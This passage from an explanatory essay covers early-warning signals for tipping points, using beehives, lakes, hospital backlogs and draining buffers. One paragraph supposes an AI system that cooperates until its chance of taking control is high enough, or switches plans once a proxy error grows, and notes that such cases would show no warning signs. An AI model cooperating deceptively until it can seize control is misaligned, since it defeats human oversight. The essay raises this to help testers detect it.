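| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was simply the fall in temperature, which doesn't depend on any theory of tipping points. Even its score of 0.66 means it ranked only about 16 or 17 of the 25 possible pairs correctly. Ten hives are too few to show that the other signs are useless, but the study gives little reason to rely on them. Temperature is also a proxy, and in some hives it stayed stable for months while the colony shrank, so part of the failure may come from measuring the wrong thing.

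Other recent work explains why warnings can fail even when a tipping point is real. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies how one system's tipping can cause another to tip. In some cases, the researchers could predict the first tipping but not the second. They also warn that choosing the variable, filter and alarm level after the event can produce signals that are accurate for past events but fail on future ones.

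A related sign is flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the worse one. *Preferential nitrogen retention characterizes current eutrophication in United States lakes* reports similar behaviour in the way many of 121 American lakes retain nutrients, and suggests that they may be nearing a critical point. This forecast would be useful to check, but nobody can tell how many of the warnings are false until some of the lakes have tipped and others haven't.

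### Breaks without slowing down

Slowing down is a symptom of one kind of break. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe three other kinds. Random fluctuations can push a system out of a state that is still stable, a large shock can suddenly push it out, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. None of these has to produce slowing down first. More variable weather will also raise the variance of a system whose stability hasn't changed. In some models, recovery speeds up before the break.

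Recovery can also slow down without a tipping point. Van Nes and Scheffer note in *Recovery Rate as Indicator of Regime Shifts* that slowing down can precede a mere increase in sensitivity. Suppose a hospital with 100 full beds frees up 20 of them a day and has 20 patients waiting. If 18 new patients arrive each day, the backlog clears in 10 days. If 19 arrive, it takes 20 days. Recovery slows as the hospital gets busier, even though there is no second stable state.

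Some of the AI cases would probably give no such warning. If a system switches to a worse plan as soon as the error in its proxy passes a certain size, its behaviour before the switch need not fluctuate or recover differently. The same goes for a system that cooperates until its chance of taking control is high enough. Testers would have to look directly for the error in the proxy or the incentive to take control.

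A simple buffer doesn't recover more slowly as it runs down either, because it has no stable level to return to and doesn't recover at all while the gap exceeds repair. Suppose an accident removes 5 units from the buffer of 50 in year 7. The buffer stays 5 units lower than it would have been and runs out in about year 11.5 instead of year 12. The same accident in year 3 would have had the same effect.

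Statistics on a buffer's ups and downs also cannot show how much of it is left. Two buffers of 50 and 100 that absorb the same acid each year fall by the same amounts until the smaller one is empty, so any calculation based only on those changes will give the same answer for both. Buffers whose repair speeds up as they drain are different, because they can settle at a stable level and may slow down before they fail.

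For a simple buffer, somebody has to measure the level directly, how fast it is falling, and whether the fall is speeding up. In year 7 of the example, the buffer of 50 has 37.5 units left and is losing 5 a year. At that rate it would last another 7.5 years, but it lasts only 5 because the gap is still growing.
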